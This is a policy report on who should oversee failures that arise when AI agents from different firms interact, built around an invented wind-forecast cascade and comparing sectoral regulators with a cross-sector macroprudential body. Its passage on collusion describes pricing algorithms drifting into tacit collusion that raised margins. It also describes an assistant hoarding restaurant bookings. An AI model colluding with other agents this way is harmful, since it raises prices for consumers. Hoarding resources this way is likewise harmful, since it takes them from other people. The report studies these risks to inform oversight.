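# Who should watch for failures that arise between AI systems

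## Failures between AI systems and the division of oversight by sector

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading, buying or changing software, without a person approving each one. Organisations that have no dealings with one another now run agents on the same markets, networks and online services, where the agents react to one another. These interactions can cause harm even when every agent works as its owner intended. Governments mostly oversee industry by sector, with separate regulators for banks, energy and aviation. Would these regulators notice a failure that began in one industry and did its damage in another, and if not, who should watch for it?

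### An invented case

The following case is invented. In a small country with a lot of wind power, an energy supplier uses an agent to buy electricity and set hourly prices for business customers. A trading firm's agent buys and sells electricity contracts. A logistics company's agent decides when several hundred electric lorries charge. It is instructed to choose the cheapest hours and never pay above a ceiling. All three agents get their weather forecasts from the same commercial service.

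One winter afternoon the service forecasts strong wind from two in the morning. Expecting power to be cheap then, the trading agent sells contracts for those hours, which pushes the price down. The supplier's agent takes the low price to mean that supply will be plentiful, so it cuts the night tariff and buys little power in advance. The logistics agent moves the whole fleet's charging to two o'clock. Then the wind arrives four hours late, well inside the forecast's margin of error. The supplier is short of power and has to buy at once, which raises the price. The trading agent hits its loss limit and buys back what it sold, and the price rises further. The supplier's agent passes the increase on to customers, and the logistics agent stops charging because the price is above its ceiling. At dawn the lorries are half charged, and for a day pharmacies across the country get no deliveries.

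None of the three regulators would record a fault, because no single firm had one. The energy regulator would check whether the supplier had met its obligations to its customers and the grid, and find that it had. The financial regulator would look for manipulation, find none, and perhaps note with approval that the loss limit had worked. The transport regulator would look at the vehicles and the drivers' hours.

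This is a failure between systems, meaning harm that arises from the way several systems interact and that can occur even when none of them is faulty. The price spike stopped the charging, which stopped the deliveries. That is a cascading failure, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The trouble began because three agents had made the same bet on the wind. That is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at the same time because they share a cause, such as the same model, data or supplier. The forecasting service is a shared dependency, meaning a model, cloud service, software product or network that many organisations rely on at once.

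The two mechanisms call for different remedies. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse fleets of agents that run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, where supervisors traditionally ask whether each bank's model is sound. Nagaraj and Lee argue that once many interacting agents share a model, the main worry becomes systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working. In their mathematical analysis, a threshold determines whether trouble spreads from agent to agent. Designers can move that threshold, for instance by dividing the agents into segments or by making them differ enough that an attack on one fails against the next. Neither measure changes the minimum risk that comes from the common exposure, which can be lowered only by preventing the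 shock or cutting the exposure. In the invented case, a fixed-price contract for the lorries would have saved the deliveries but left the other two agents relying on the same forecast.

### What goes wrong when agents meet

Failures between AI systems don't require advanced AI. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions the episode in a footnote. The survey sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

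Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, traffic is safe if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if some do each. In one simulation by Hammond and colleagues, a model trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and a model trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Their low-stakes example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In a more serious example, a bank could lose its deposits if enough assistants looking for better deals moved their owners' savings at once.

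Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. From 2017, German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms that adjusted to competitors. Economists found that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors and by 28% at stations with exactly one competitor. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had become collusive as they adapted, which required no agreement among the owners.

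The night of the late wind counts as a conflict under these definitions, even though the firms had no dispute, because all three would have done better had the lorries charged in turns. The conditions that made the failure likely matter more than the label. Hammond and colleagues list seven such risk factors, which can operate whatever the agents' goals are. One is network effects, where small changes in how agents connect alter the behaviour of the whole group. Another is destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. Hammond and colleagues also point out that a system can work as intended locally while adding to serious harm globally, and that developers test their systems in isolation. The test results from the three invented firms would therefore not have shown a regulator any problem.

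Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, start from many of the same risks in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* and examine their effects on whole systems. They count a risk as systemic if the event would seriously impair a large part of a system of people and technology, or seriously damage social values, assets or goods. Good behaviour by the components, which they call the micro level, does not guarantee good behaviour by the whole, the macro level, so judging the effects requires looking at the whole. One risk they name is "Lack of System-Level Safety", in which individually safe agents form an unsafe whole. This can happen because components interact in ways nobody anticipated, or because of surprising behaviour along a known pathway. The invented case is closer to the second, since the supplier sent its prices to the lorries every night.

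Darius and colleagues mainly add an account of how a system's overall behaviour affects the agents within it. They imagine an electricity grid in which agents manage homes, pools of small generators and energy trading. Minor good news leads a few trading agents to buy, and the price rises a little. Other agents buy because the price is rising. The trade press reports the rise, agents that read the news buy again, and the price climbs further above the cost of generating power until a power-station outage or profit-taking brings it down. In a second pattern, two pricing agents each learn that the other will match an increase, and prices stay high. Darius and colleagues think that the two patterns could reinforce each other. The first pattern runs through the news media, where an energy regulator has no authority.

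These scenarios are inferred from what trading agents can already do and from how people behave in markets. The herding in energy markets that Darius and colleagues cite took place among market participants in general during crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and they do not claim that a mature trading agent would follow prices blindly. They have shown how such a loop could close, but how often one would is still unknown.

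### Who controls the agents

Neither taxonomy settles whose job it is to intervene. The most useful source on that question is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a study by Gradient Institute researchers for the Australian government. It sorts deployments into three settings by the least amount of shared governance that binds any two agents in them.

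Singular governance, in which one organisation controls every agent, is the simplest arrangement. An insurer that runs a chain of agents to process claims can read all the logs, test the whole chain in a sandbox and switch it off. Agents that are safe individually may still be unsafe together, and a flaw in one specification appears in every copy of the agent at once, which would not happen in a workforce of independently minded employees. The organisation is clearly responsible for dealing with these failures.

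Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from an intermediary such as a marketplace. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. No participant in such an arrangement sees everything, so a firm can have a perfect view of its own agents without seeing the wider pattern they help create. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap.

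Their example is a market such as retail energy, with a few sellers and many agents shopping for households. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large number of customers switch to it overnight. The seller raises its price to cope, the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, and the same thing happens there. Because the market has a rulebook, participants can add remedies to it. They can agree to report incidents, test their agents jointly, delay transactions, or install circuit breakers that automatically pause or limit activity once it crosses a set threshold.

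Responsibility is hardest to assign in open environments, where agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure and the only common rules are standards that people choose to adopt. No platform sits between the participants, so nobody is in a position to see a dangerous pattern, and nobody is responsible for maintaining the tools to detect one. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a registry of software tools or an identity service, no single operator can halt it. Operators would have to stop together, but according to Reid and colleagues they have no forum for arranging that and no clear legal cover for the interruption they would cause.

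Blame for these failures is also hard to assign. Hammond and colleagues observe that if neither the developer nor the user of a single agent intended a harm or could reasonably have expected it, both may escape liability. If several agents were involved, a court would also have to divide responsibility among them. A strong sector regulator at least has the standing to demand an explanation, but Reid and colleagues conclude that in the open setting some risks fall to no existing actor. They map this gap but do not recommend who should fill it.

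The settings also overlap. In the invented case, the supplier and the trading firm both trade under the electricity market's rules, so that part of the chain is federated. The logistics company never signed up to those rules, and the pharmacies had no reason to know they existed. A failure that began under the market's rules therefore harmed businesses outside them. A firm can also change setting without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a company that built its service agent for human customers joins a larger system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

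As of mid-2026 the open setting was still small. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and they tightly controlled agents that deal with the public. But the setting is fairly clearly growing. In January 2026 Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Of the tools that agents can get from online servers, 6% showed signs of AI authorship in early 2025 and 62% did a year later, so agents increasingly depend on tools that other agents wrote.

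### Why oversight follows sectors, and four alternatives

Dividing oversight by sector was sensible. Legislatures created regulators one industry at a time, often after a disaster, and gave each the powers it needed to address that industry's dangers. Knowing how to judge whether a bank holds enough capital does not qualify someone to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Darius and colleagues, though interested in whole systems, give this division some support by insisting that systemic risks depend on the domain. For example, a cyberattack that blacked out the power network might also disable devices in the gas network, but the pipes would still contain gas.

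Financial supervisors have gone further than those in any other sector in looking beyond the single firm. They oversee the financial system as a whole (macroprudential oversight) as well as each firm individually (microprudential oversight). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concentrates on finance for this reason and finds the equivalent risks to other systems less clear. It cites the UK Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests, by the end of 2026, to assess how firms would fare in a specified bad scenario. But correlated failure is not peculiar to finance. The paper also expects that agents with similar models and overlapping training data could settle on the same mistaken approach to sharing personal data or removing content from online platforms.

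The question of who should watch has four main answers. One is to keep the sector regulators and have them pool what they see. Another is to create an authority or council to watch for risks that cross sectors. A third is to rely on the companies that run the shared models, clouds and platforms, since the agents' traffic passes through their machines. People who doubt that anyone will spot the trouble in time prefer to build limits into the systems themselves, such as circuit breakers, which work whether or not anyone understands what is happening.

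The choice between them depends largely on facts. If failures between agents mostly stay inside one industry, the existing regulators need little more than better instruments. If the failures cross industries, much depends on how much of the trouble is visible from within one sector. In the invented case, the energy regulator could see the prices all night but not the lorries. A wider view, whoever has it, is worth having only if it leads to action. A council that could see the whole chain could not have kept the charging from stopping if it had no power over any part of the chain and no one was willing to take its call at three in the morning.

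## The case for sector regulators who work together

One argument for leaving oversight with sector regulators is that they can already give a firm a binding order at any hour. The regulators for energy, aviation and finance have inspectors, a legal right to demand records and years of dealings with the firms they oversee. A new authority would need a long time to acquire any of these. When pension funds had to sell British government bonds quickly in 2022, the Bank of England could start buying within days because it already had the mandate, the money and a trading desk.

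Industry knowledge matters most when AI agents behave unusually. If forty trading agents sell the same bond in the same minute, they may be rebalancing portfolios at the end of the month or starting a run. A burst of buying in an electricity market may only mean that a power station has shut down unexpectedly. Someone monitoring every industry would see two spikes in trading and have to ask a specialist which one to worry about. On this view, specialists should do the monitoring and alert colleagues in other sectors when trouble looks likely to spread to them.

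Specialist regulators can also look beyond individual firms. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents that trade, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament from Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. They want to know when such agents would herd, meaning buy or sell together, and so make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether agents would do less harm if their objectives took account of public policy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, monitors AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, in financial markets, among the suppliers of AI services, and in cyberattacks. It has asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. All this falls within a financial authority's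 ordinary remit, and the herding work is aimed at failures in which no single firm is at fault.

### Britain's existing regulators and their central support

The UK government made this position national policy in March 2023. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rejected a single AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision, and had no statutory force. The government reasoned that the danger depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that sorts complaints for a clothes shop doesn't need the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general one to judge what rules the diagnostic chatbot needs.

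The white paper proposed a central government team because some risks would fall between regulators. The team would assess AI risks across the whole economy, look out for new ones and help regulators to coordinate. In February 2024 the government said that it was recruiting people for this cross-sector monitoring in its science and technology department, and that it would consult on an economy-wide register of AI risks.

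This central risk function is the part of the British model that bears most directly on failures between systems, but it is unclear what became of it after a new government took office in July 2024. In April 2026, Breeden listed the domestic bodies with which the Bank works on AI. She named the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but not a central risk function. She was defending the Bank against a charge of doing too little, so she had good reason to mention any useful help from central government, though the omission does not prove that the team has stopped work.

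The regulators for competition, data protection and communications founded the Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, joined in 2021. The members publish a joint work plan and pool research. In 2024 they piloted an advice service that let companies whose products came under more than one of them ask a question once and get one informal answer.

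That is useful, but it falls well short of monitoring how agents interact. The Forum has no powers of its own, so it cannot demand an agent's logs or order a pause, and each member still acts under its own statute. Its membership reflects the problems of online services and includes no regulator for energy or transport. If the invented country in the late wind example had copied the Forum, only one of the three regulators that examined that night would have been a member.

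### How the finance regulators reach a shared supplier

Financial authorities have gone well beyond voluntary cooperation, and their method is the best evidence that sector regulators can deal with a shared dependency. A bank that rents computing from a cloud provider can negotiate terms for itself, but it can't inspect the provider on behalf of every other bank. The Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that dealing with this risk would probably require new law. Parliament passed a law in 2023 that created the category of critical third party, a supplier whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

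The regulators first look for candidates, using the criteria in the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024). They count how many financial firms use the supplier, give weight to the most important firms, and ask whether a disruption could spread through the services those firms provide. They also consider whether customers could move to another supplier in time and whether the supplier has direct access to firms' assets.

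If a supplier seems to qualify, the regulators recommend it to the Treasury, which does its own analysis, hears the company's objections and decides. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation. The whole procedure should take six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

A company's duties begin as soon as it is designated. It must assess its own compliance, first in an interim report and then every year, and test how it would cope with severe disruption. It must also rehearse its incident response with a representative sample of customers. The regulators treat the self-assessment as a starting point for their own questions. They can demand information from the company and others in its group, or appoint an outside expert to investigate. They can also direct the company to do something, or to stop doing it, wherever that would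 advance their objectives, and censure it publicly if it breaks the rules.

Three authorities share these powers: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The law requires them to coordinate, and each must consult the others before using its powers over a supplier. They coordinate through a joint forum and try to agree on a single list of actions for each company. A forum of regulators can therefore be effective, and this one works because its members have powers to coordinate and a legal duty to do so.

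By late 2026 the Treasury had designated nine suppliers. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four, all cloud providers: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Their oversight began on 13 July. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). BlackRock is on the list as a supplier because other institutions manage their investments on its software, Aladdin.

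None of the nine companies the Treasury designated mainly develops AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but the Treasury designated them for their role as cloud providers. Breeden's letter confirms that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if an interruption to its service would endanger financial stability.

The legal test concerns a failure or disruption of the service, and the duties that follow are mostly about keeping it running and restoring it quickly. A model that stays online all day but leads two hundred trading agents to the same mistake has not been disrupted. The weather service in the invented case also stayed online. Supervisors would have to catch these correlated failures by other means, such as the Bank's herding simulations, which are still at the research stage.

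The regime is also very new. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported on 24 November that the three regulators were still consulting on who should pay for it, with replies due in January 2027. In an earlier consultation on the rules, suppliers wanted to keep compliance costs down, while the financial firms that depend on them wanted more accountability and information. The firms' request for more information suggests that customers learn rather little about a supplier's weaknesses from buying its services.

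### Europe's version and the international guidance

The European Union moved earlier and on a larger scale. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also gives financial supervisors oversight of suppliers that many financial firms share. In November 2025, the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designated 19 such suppliers, eight months before British oversight of any supplier began. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* lists the big cloud providers among them, as well as the European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

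The two laws divide the work differently. In Britain, a government ministry picks the suppliers and three regulators jointly oversee each one. In the EU, the supervisory authorities pick them, and one authority takes the lead for each supplier. The lead overseer can inspect a company and penalise it for withholding information, but it issues its conclusions as recommendations. If the company declines to follow them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using the service. That threat is much weaker when the banks have no alternative supplier, and the British power to give the supplier a direct order looks stronger on paper. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) also reported, in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, that EU supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be limited even with EU subsidiaries on the list.

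Since the same few companies appear on both lists, the two sets of supervisors have good reason to share information. They signed an agreement to do so in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). This supports the sectoral approach. Financial supervisors in London and Frankfurt use the same vocabulary and similar legal tests, so they may find it easier to work with each other than with a transport regulator in their own city.

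Internationally, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 countries but cannot bind them. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) groups them under governance of the whole organisation, management of each AI system from the choice of model to human oversight, and cyber risk. Boards, for example, should set the direction for AI and make sure someone is accountable for it.

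The FSB's consultation warned that agents' autonomy can create risks that materialise very fast, that their actions may be difficult or impossible to undo, and that firms may struggle to spot a bad decision as it happens. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported that one of the FSB's suggestions is to adapt staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". This is a sensible way for a bank to manage its own agents, but it doesn't address what happens when two banks' agents interact, even if each follows its own bank's rules. Although the FSB exists to protect the whole system, the practices are addressed to individual institutions and are microprudential in that sense.

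At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey warned that the most advanced AI models may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, according to the FSB's (2026) summary. If attackers use such a model to find a flaw in software that many banks run, they can disrupt all of those banks at the same time, causing a correlated failure. Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked financial institutions to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. The risks "will not respect national borders", Bailey wrote, as quoted in Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026). The risks also cross industries, since a power company may run the same software as a bank.

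### The quarrel over "wait and see"

Supporters of sector regulators say that Parliament can hold them to account. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, tried to do so in a January 2026 report that described their approach to AI as "wait and see". The committee asked the Bank and the FCA for AI-specific stress tests and told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It also complained that it could not see why ministers had been so slow, more than a year after the regime began.

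Breeden rejected the description in her reply of 1 April. She pointed to the Bank's 2023 guidance on banks' use of models, and to a forum with industry, set up in May 2025, whose members were studying reliance on a few model suppliers and the spread of market shocks through AI. Her main defence was the Financial Policy Committee's finding that financial firms had not yet adopted agents, or other advanced AI, in a way that would threaten the system. She said the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, and that the Bank would act when the evidence justified it.

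She gave the Committee less than it had asked for on stress tests. The Bank agreed that they were valuable, but she said it would use an analysis of a range of AI scenarios to inform its existing tests, rather than promising a separate AI exercise. It would also include AI in the exercises in which financial firms rehearse cyberattacks and breakdowns. This has some merit because a crisis involving AI agents would also involve debt, falling prices and frightened investors, and a test that isolated the AI might miss how these combine. But a general exercise can also overlook what the agents themselves would do.

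The Committee published the letter on 16 April. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, quoted the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, who was pleased that the Bank was tackling the problem "to some extent" but perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia". The government announced the first four designations twelve weeks after the letter was published. The Committee was not solely responsible, because a Treasury minister had already told it to expect the first decisions that year. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* also mentions the cloud outage of October 2025, which had hit numerous financial firms and made the danger hard to ignore.

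"Wait and see" was unfair to the Bank given how much work it was doing, but it was closer to the truth about what the Bank had required anyone to do, since much of Breeden's list consists of surveys, round tables and guidance. Waiting is reasonable while agents are not yet dangerous, provided that the Bank notices when that changes. Its main survey of AI in finance, run with the FCA, takes place every two years. Supervisors also talk to firms between surveys, but two years is a long gap for a risk that the Bank itself thinks might rise rapidly.

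The episode still supports the sectoral model. Members of Parliament knew whom to blame, made specific demands of named institutions and got a point-by-point reply within three months. They could not have done this for the undelivered medicines in the invented case, because no institution was responsible for the failure.

### The supplier that every industry uses

A cloud provider may host hospital records and freight schedules alongside bank payments, but the finance regulators can examine it only as a supplier to finance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms. If the hospitals use a different service from the same provider, responsibility for its weaknesses falls to someone else, or possibly to no one.

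The method of selection has the same blind spot, and this is the more damaging form of the objection. When the regulators measure how many customers depend on a supplier, they count only financial firms. A company that served three small banks, most hospitals and half the lorries in the country might never come up for designation. Each regulator could reasonably find its own industry's dependence tolerable, while nobody measured the total. A voluntary forum might combine the figures if somebody thought to ask for them, but it could not order the supplier to do anything.

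Supporters have a good case when at least one strong regulator has power over a supplier. Data centres and login systems rarely serve only one industry, so if the finance regulators make a cloud provider fix a weakness in them, hospitals that use them benefit too. The Bank's 2024 document commits the finance regulators to work with other domestic authorities when an incident crosses sectors, and allows them to use what they know about suppliers to help other regulators where the law permits. Parliament could turn that permission into a duty, as it did for cooperation among the three finance regulators.

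The government could also give other regulators the same reach, and has begun to consider it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let the regulators of essential services such as energy, transport, health and water designate critical suppliers of their own. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers proposed to go further in August 2026. A minister would be able to forbid a power or water company to buy from a given supplier, and to require it to remove that supplier's equipment. These ministerial powers are meant for suppliers that the government distrusts on national security grounds, so they would be of little use against a trusted supplier with a bad forecast. Ministers could also keep the supplier's name secret, which would make it harder for anyone outside the affected companies to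 learn from the case. But the proposals show that a government can reach a supplier across many industries without first creating an authority to watch them all.

So the gap around shared suppliers looks more like unfinished legislation than a flaw in the sectoral approach. Closing it could take years. In finance, five years passed between the Financial Policy Committee's call for new measures and the first day of oversight, even though financial regulators are well staffed and can charge the industry for the work. A water or transport regulator would start with fewer resources.

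The answer is much weaker where agents affect one another without sharing a supplier. The electricity price that stopped the lorries from charging was not a service that anyone could designate. The energy regulator could have warned the transport regulator in a short call, but only if it had known that the lorries were charging on the tariff it was looking at, and it had never had a reason to ask.

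## The case for one body that watches every sector

In the invented case, no rule required the energy regulator to find out who was charging lorries on the night tariff. Supporters of a cross-sector body want someone to be responsible for such questions. The body would leave licences and inspections to the existing regulators. It would look for forecasts, models, prices and services that agents in several industries respond to, and work out what would happen if all those agents responded at once. The idea comes from finance, where supervisors learned that they could check every bank carefully and still miss a developing crisis.

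### How sound firms can make an unsound system

Banking supervisors used the word "macro-prudential" loosely in the late 1970s, when they worried about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. Andrew Crockett gave it a precise meaning in a speech to supervisors in Basel, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000). He was then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and chair of the forum that later became the FSB.

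In Crockett's terms, microprudential supervisors try to keep each institution from failing, chiefly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential supervisors try to limit the damage to the economy when a large part of the financial system is in trouble. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor cares equally about every security, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the whole portfolio and can accept the occasional loss of a small one.

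Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, sharpened the contrast between microprudential and macroprudential supervision. A microprudential supervisor treats risk as something that happens to a firm, so it fits each firm's limits to that firm's own risks and ignores the chance that several firms will fail together. A macroprudential supervisor assumes that firms create part of the risk by how they respond to it, so it decides how large a loss the whole system can bear, then sets each firm's limits according to how much that firm would add to the total loss.

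From the macroprudential point of view, sound firms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound system. An economy can absorb some failures, and the steps firms take to stay sound can weaken the system. Crockett gives the example of a bank that tightens its lending in a recession. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank does it, the recession deepens and more of their existing borrowers default.

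For example, suppose ten funds each hold 100 of the same asset, financed by 90 of debt and 10 of the owners' own money, or equity. Each fund has a rule that its assets must equal ten times its equity. If the asset's price falls by 1%, each fund has assets of 99 and still owes 90, so its equity is 9. Its rule now allows assets of only 90, so it sells 9 and uses the proceeds to repay debt.

Suppose every unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%. The ten funds together sell 90 units, which cuts the price by another 0.9%, whereas one fund selling alone would cut it by only 0.09%. Each fund loses 0.81 on its remaining 90, leaving it with assets of 89.19 and equity of 8.19. The rule now allows assets of 81.9, so each fund must sell another 7.29, which lowers the price again. By the time the selling tapers off, the price has fallen by about 4% and each fund has lost about 35% of its equity. If only one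 fund had followed the rule, it would have lost about 11% of its equity. If each sale moved the price twice as much, every fund's second sale would be 14.58, larger than its first.

A supervisor who examined any one of these funds would approve of its conduct, since after every sale its assets were exactly ten times its equity. To foresee the trouble, someone would have to know that all ten funds had the same rule and the same asset, and how far their selling would move the price. Each fund's books show only its own rule and holdings, not the effect of the combined selling.

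Crockett thought that costly crises more often began because many institutions were exposed to the same risk than because one institution's failure brought down the rest. The cause he thought more common corresponds to what this report calls correlated failure among AI agents, though the selling that follows can then cascade.

Supervisors took up the idea slowly. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Knight (2006), Crockett's successor at the BIS, welcomed the progress so far but saw analytical, institutional and political obstacles. After the global financial crisis two years later, governments created committees and councils to watch the whole financial system. Yet Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, still described macroprudential measures as work in progress, fourteen years after Crockett made the case for them in this one industry.

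### From funds to AI agents

The argument carries over to AI agents wherever several of them respond to a signal and also change it. In the invented case, the trading agent's loss limit was as sensible as the funds' borrowing rule and had a similar effect, forcing the agent to buy when the price was already rising. The signal could also be the speed of a data centre. Suppose a hundred companies in different industries use agents to manage their computing, and each agent moves its work to another data centre when the current one slows down. The next data centre slows under the extra load, and all the agents move again. Each company's engineers would find that their agent had done what they asked.

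Crockett's warning about comparing firms with their peers also applies to AI agents. Supervisors like to look for the bank that differs from the average, which assumes that the average is right. If most agents in a market run on one model, the average largely reflects how that model behaves, and the agent that stands out may be the only one not making a mistake the others share.

Crockett observed that measures of financial risk tend to look best just before a crisis, when prices are high and few borrowers are defaulting. Something similar could plausibly happen with agents. After a year without incidents, companies may remove human checks and give their agents bigger budgets, so the danger grows while the record looks good. A cross-sector body would have to treat a quiet year as a reason to look harder, even though the lack of incidents would make its own funding harder to justify.

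A cross-sector body could do this kind of work without keeping staff on duty overnight. Crockett wanted supervisors to look for weaknesses that build up before a crisis because "we may not know exactly when the rainy day will come." In the invented case, the body could have found months earlier that three agents relied on the same forecast. It could then have asked what each would do if the wind came late, and warned the logistics company.

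Existing macroprudential tools may not be enough to catch failures that emerge when AI agents interact. The July 2026 paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and five student researchers at Queen Mary University of London, argues that these tools focus on human failure instead. Reed and his co-authors expect herding among agents to be faster and stronger than before.

They go too far in saying that correlated behaviour among people is always intentional, and that competition and competition law deter it. People have long herded without intending to. None of the ten fund managers meant to act together, and a limit on borrowing restrains a fund whether a person or an agent runs it. Agents mainly add speed and make it harder to know in advance who will act alike. A supervisor can read a fund's borrowing rule, but two agents from different suppliers may share a habit from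 their training that neither owner knows about.

### Where the analogy with finance fails

Losses in finance are measured in money, so supervisors can add one bank's losses to another's and compare the total with the harm to the economy, which Borio measured in lost output. Crockett cited estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that put the direct cost of banking crises above 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over 15 years. Failures between AI agents might cause a day without medicines, a blackout or the removal of thousands of lawful posts from a website. An economist could price some of this, but a pharmacy's lost sales are a poor measure of what its customers suffered. Without such a total, a cross-sector body could not decide how much harm the whole system can bear and divide that allowance among the firms.

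Supervisors also know a good deal about what banks own and owe, because banks have to report it. No comparable record shows which model each AI agent runs on, where its data come from and what it can do without approval. A legislature could require companies to register their larger deployments, but the register would go out of date quickly, since an agent can start using a new tool or another agent halfway through a task.

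Someone would also have to decide which deployments were large enough to list. Crockett wanted supervisors to pay most attention to the banks that mattered most to the system, and size is a fair guide to which banks those are. But a company with a few hundred lorries would probably fall below any threshold, even if every pharmacy in the country depended on it. A forecasting service with customers in several industries would be much easier to spot, so the body would be better at finding services that several industries share than at tracing what depended on them.

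Companies also have a reason to keep poor records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence that a regulator can use against it, while a firm that barely monitors it can plead ignorance. A body that gathered information but had no power to punish might therefore learn more than an enforcement agency.

The hardest thing to replace is the lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to sound institutions in an emergency when nobody else will. A central bank could stop the ten funds' selling by lending to them or buying the asset, because it can create money, but nobody can create charged lorries that way. Although industries keep reserves, such as spare power stations and stocks of medicine, a hospital can't borrow a power company's spare turbine to make up for a missed delivery. A cross-sector body would therefore have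 to rely much more on prevention than financial authorities do. Crockett worried that banks take more risks when they expect a rescue, and a cross-sector body would at least avoid that problem.

Macroprudential thinking offers a good reason to watch the whole system but much less guidance on how to respond to the problems found. A body built on it would be good at asking firms and regulators awkward questions, but it would have to develop most of its remedies itself.

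### Proposals for an AI stability body

The proposal closest to the financial model is "technoprudentialism", from *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023). Ian Bremmer heads Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the AI company Inflection. They called for new institutions with a mandate like the macroprudential role of the FSB, the BIS and the IMF, to identify and reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation.

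Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes a scientific panel, convened by the United Nations, to establish the facts. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor one another to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would pool expertise, assess weaknesses in the whole system and coordinate the response to disruption, with support from national regulators and international standard-setters. It would also work closely with the big technology companies, which Eurasia Group compares to systemically important banks.

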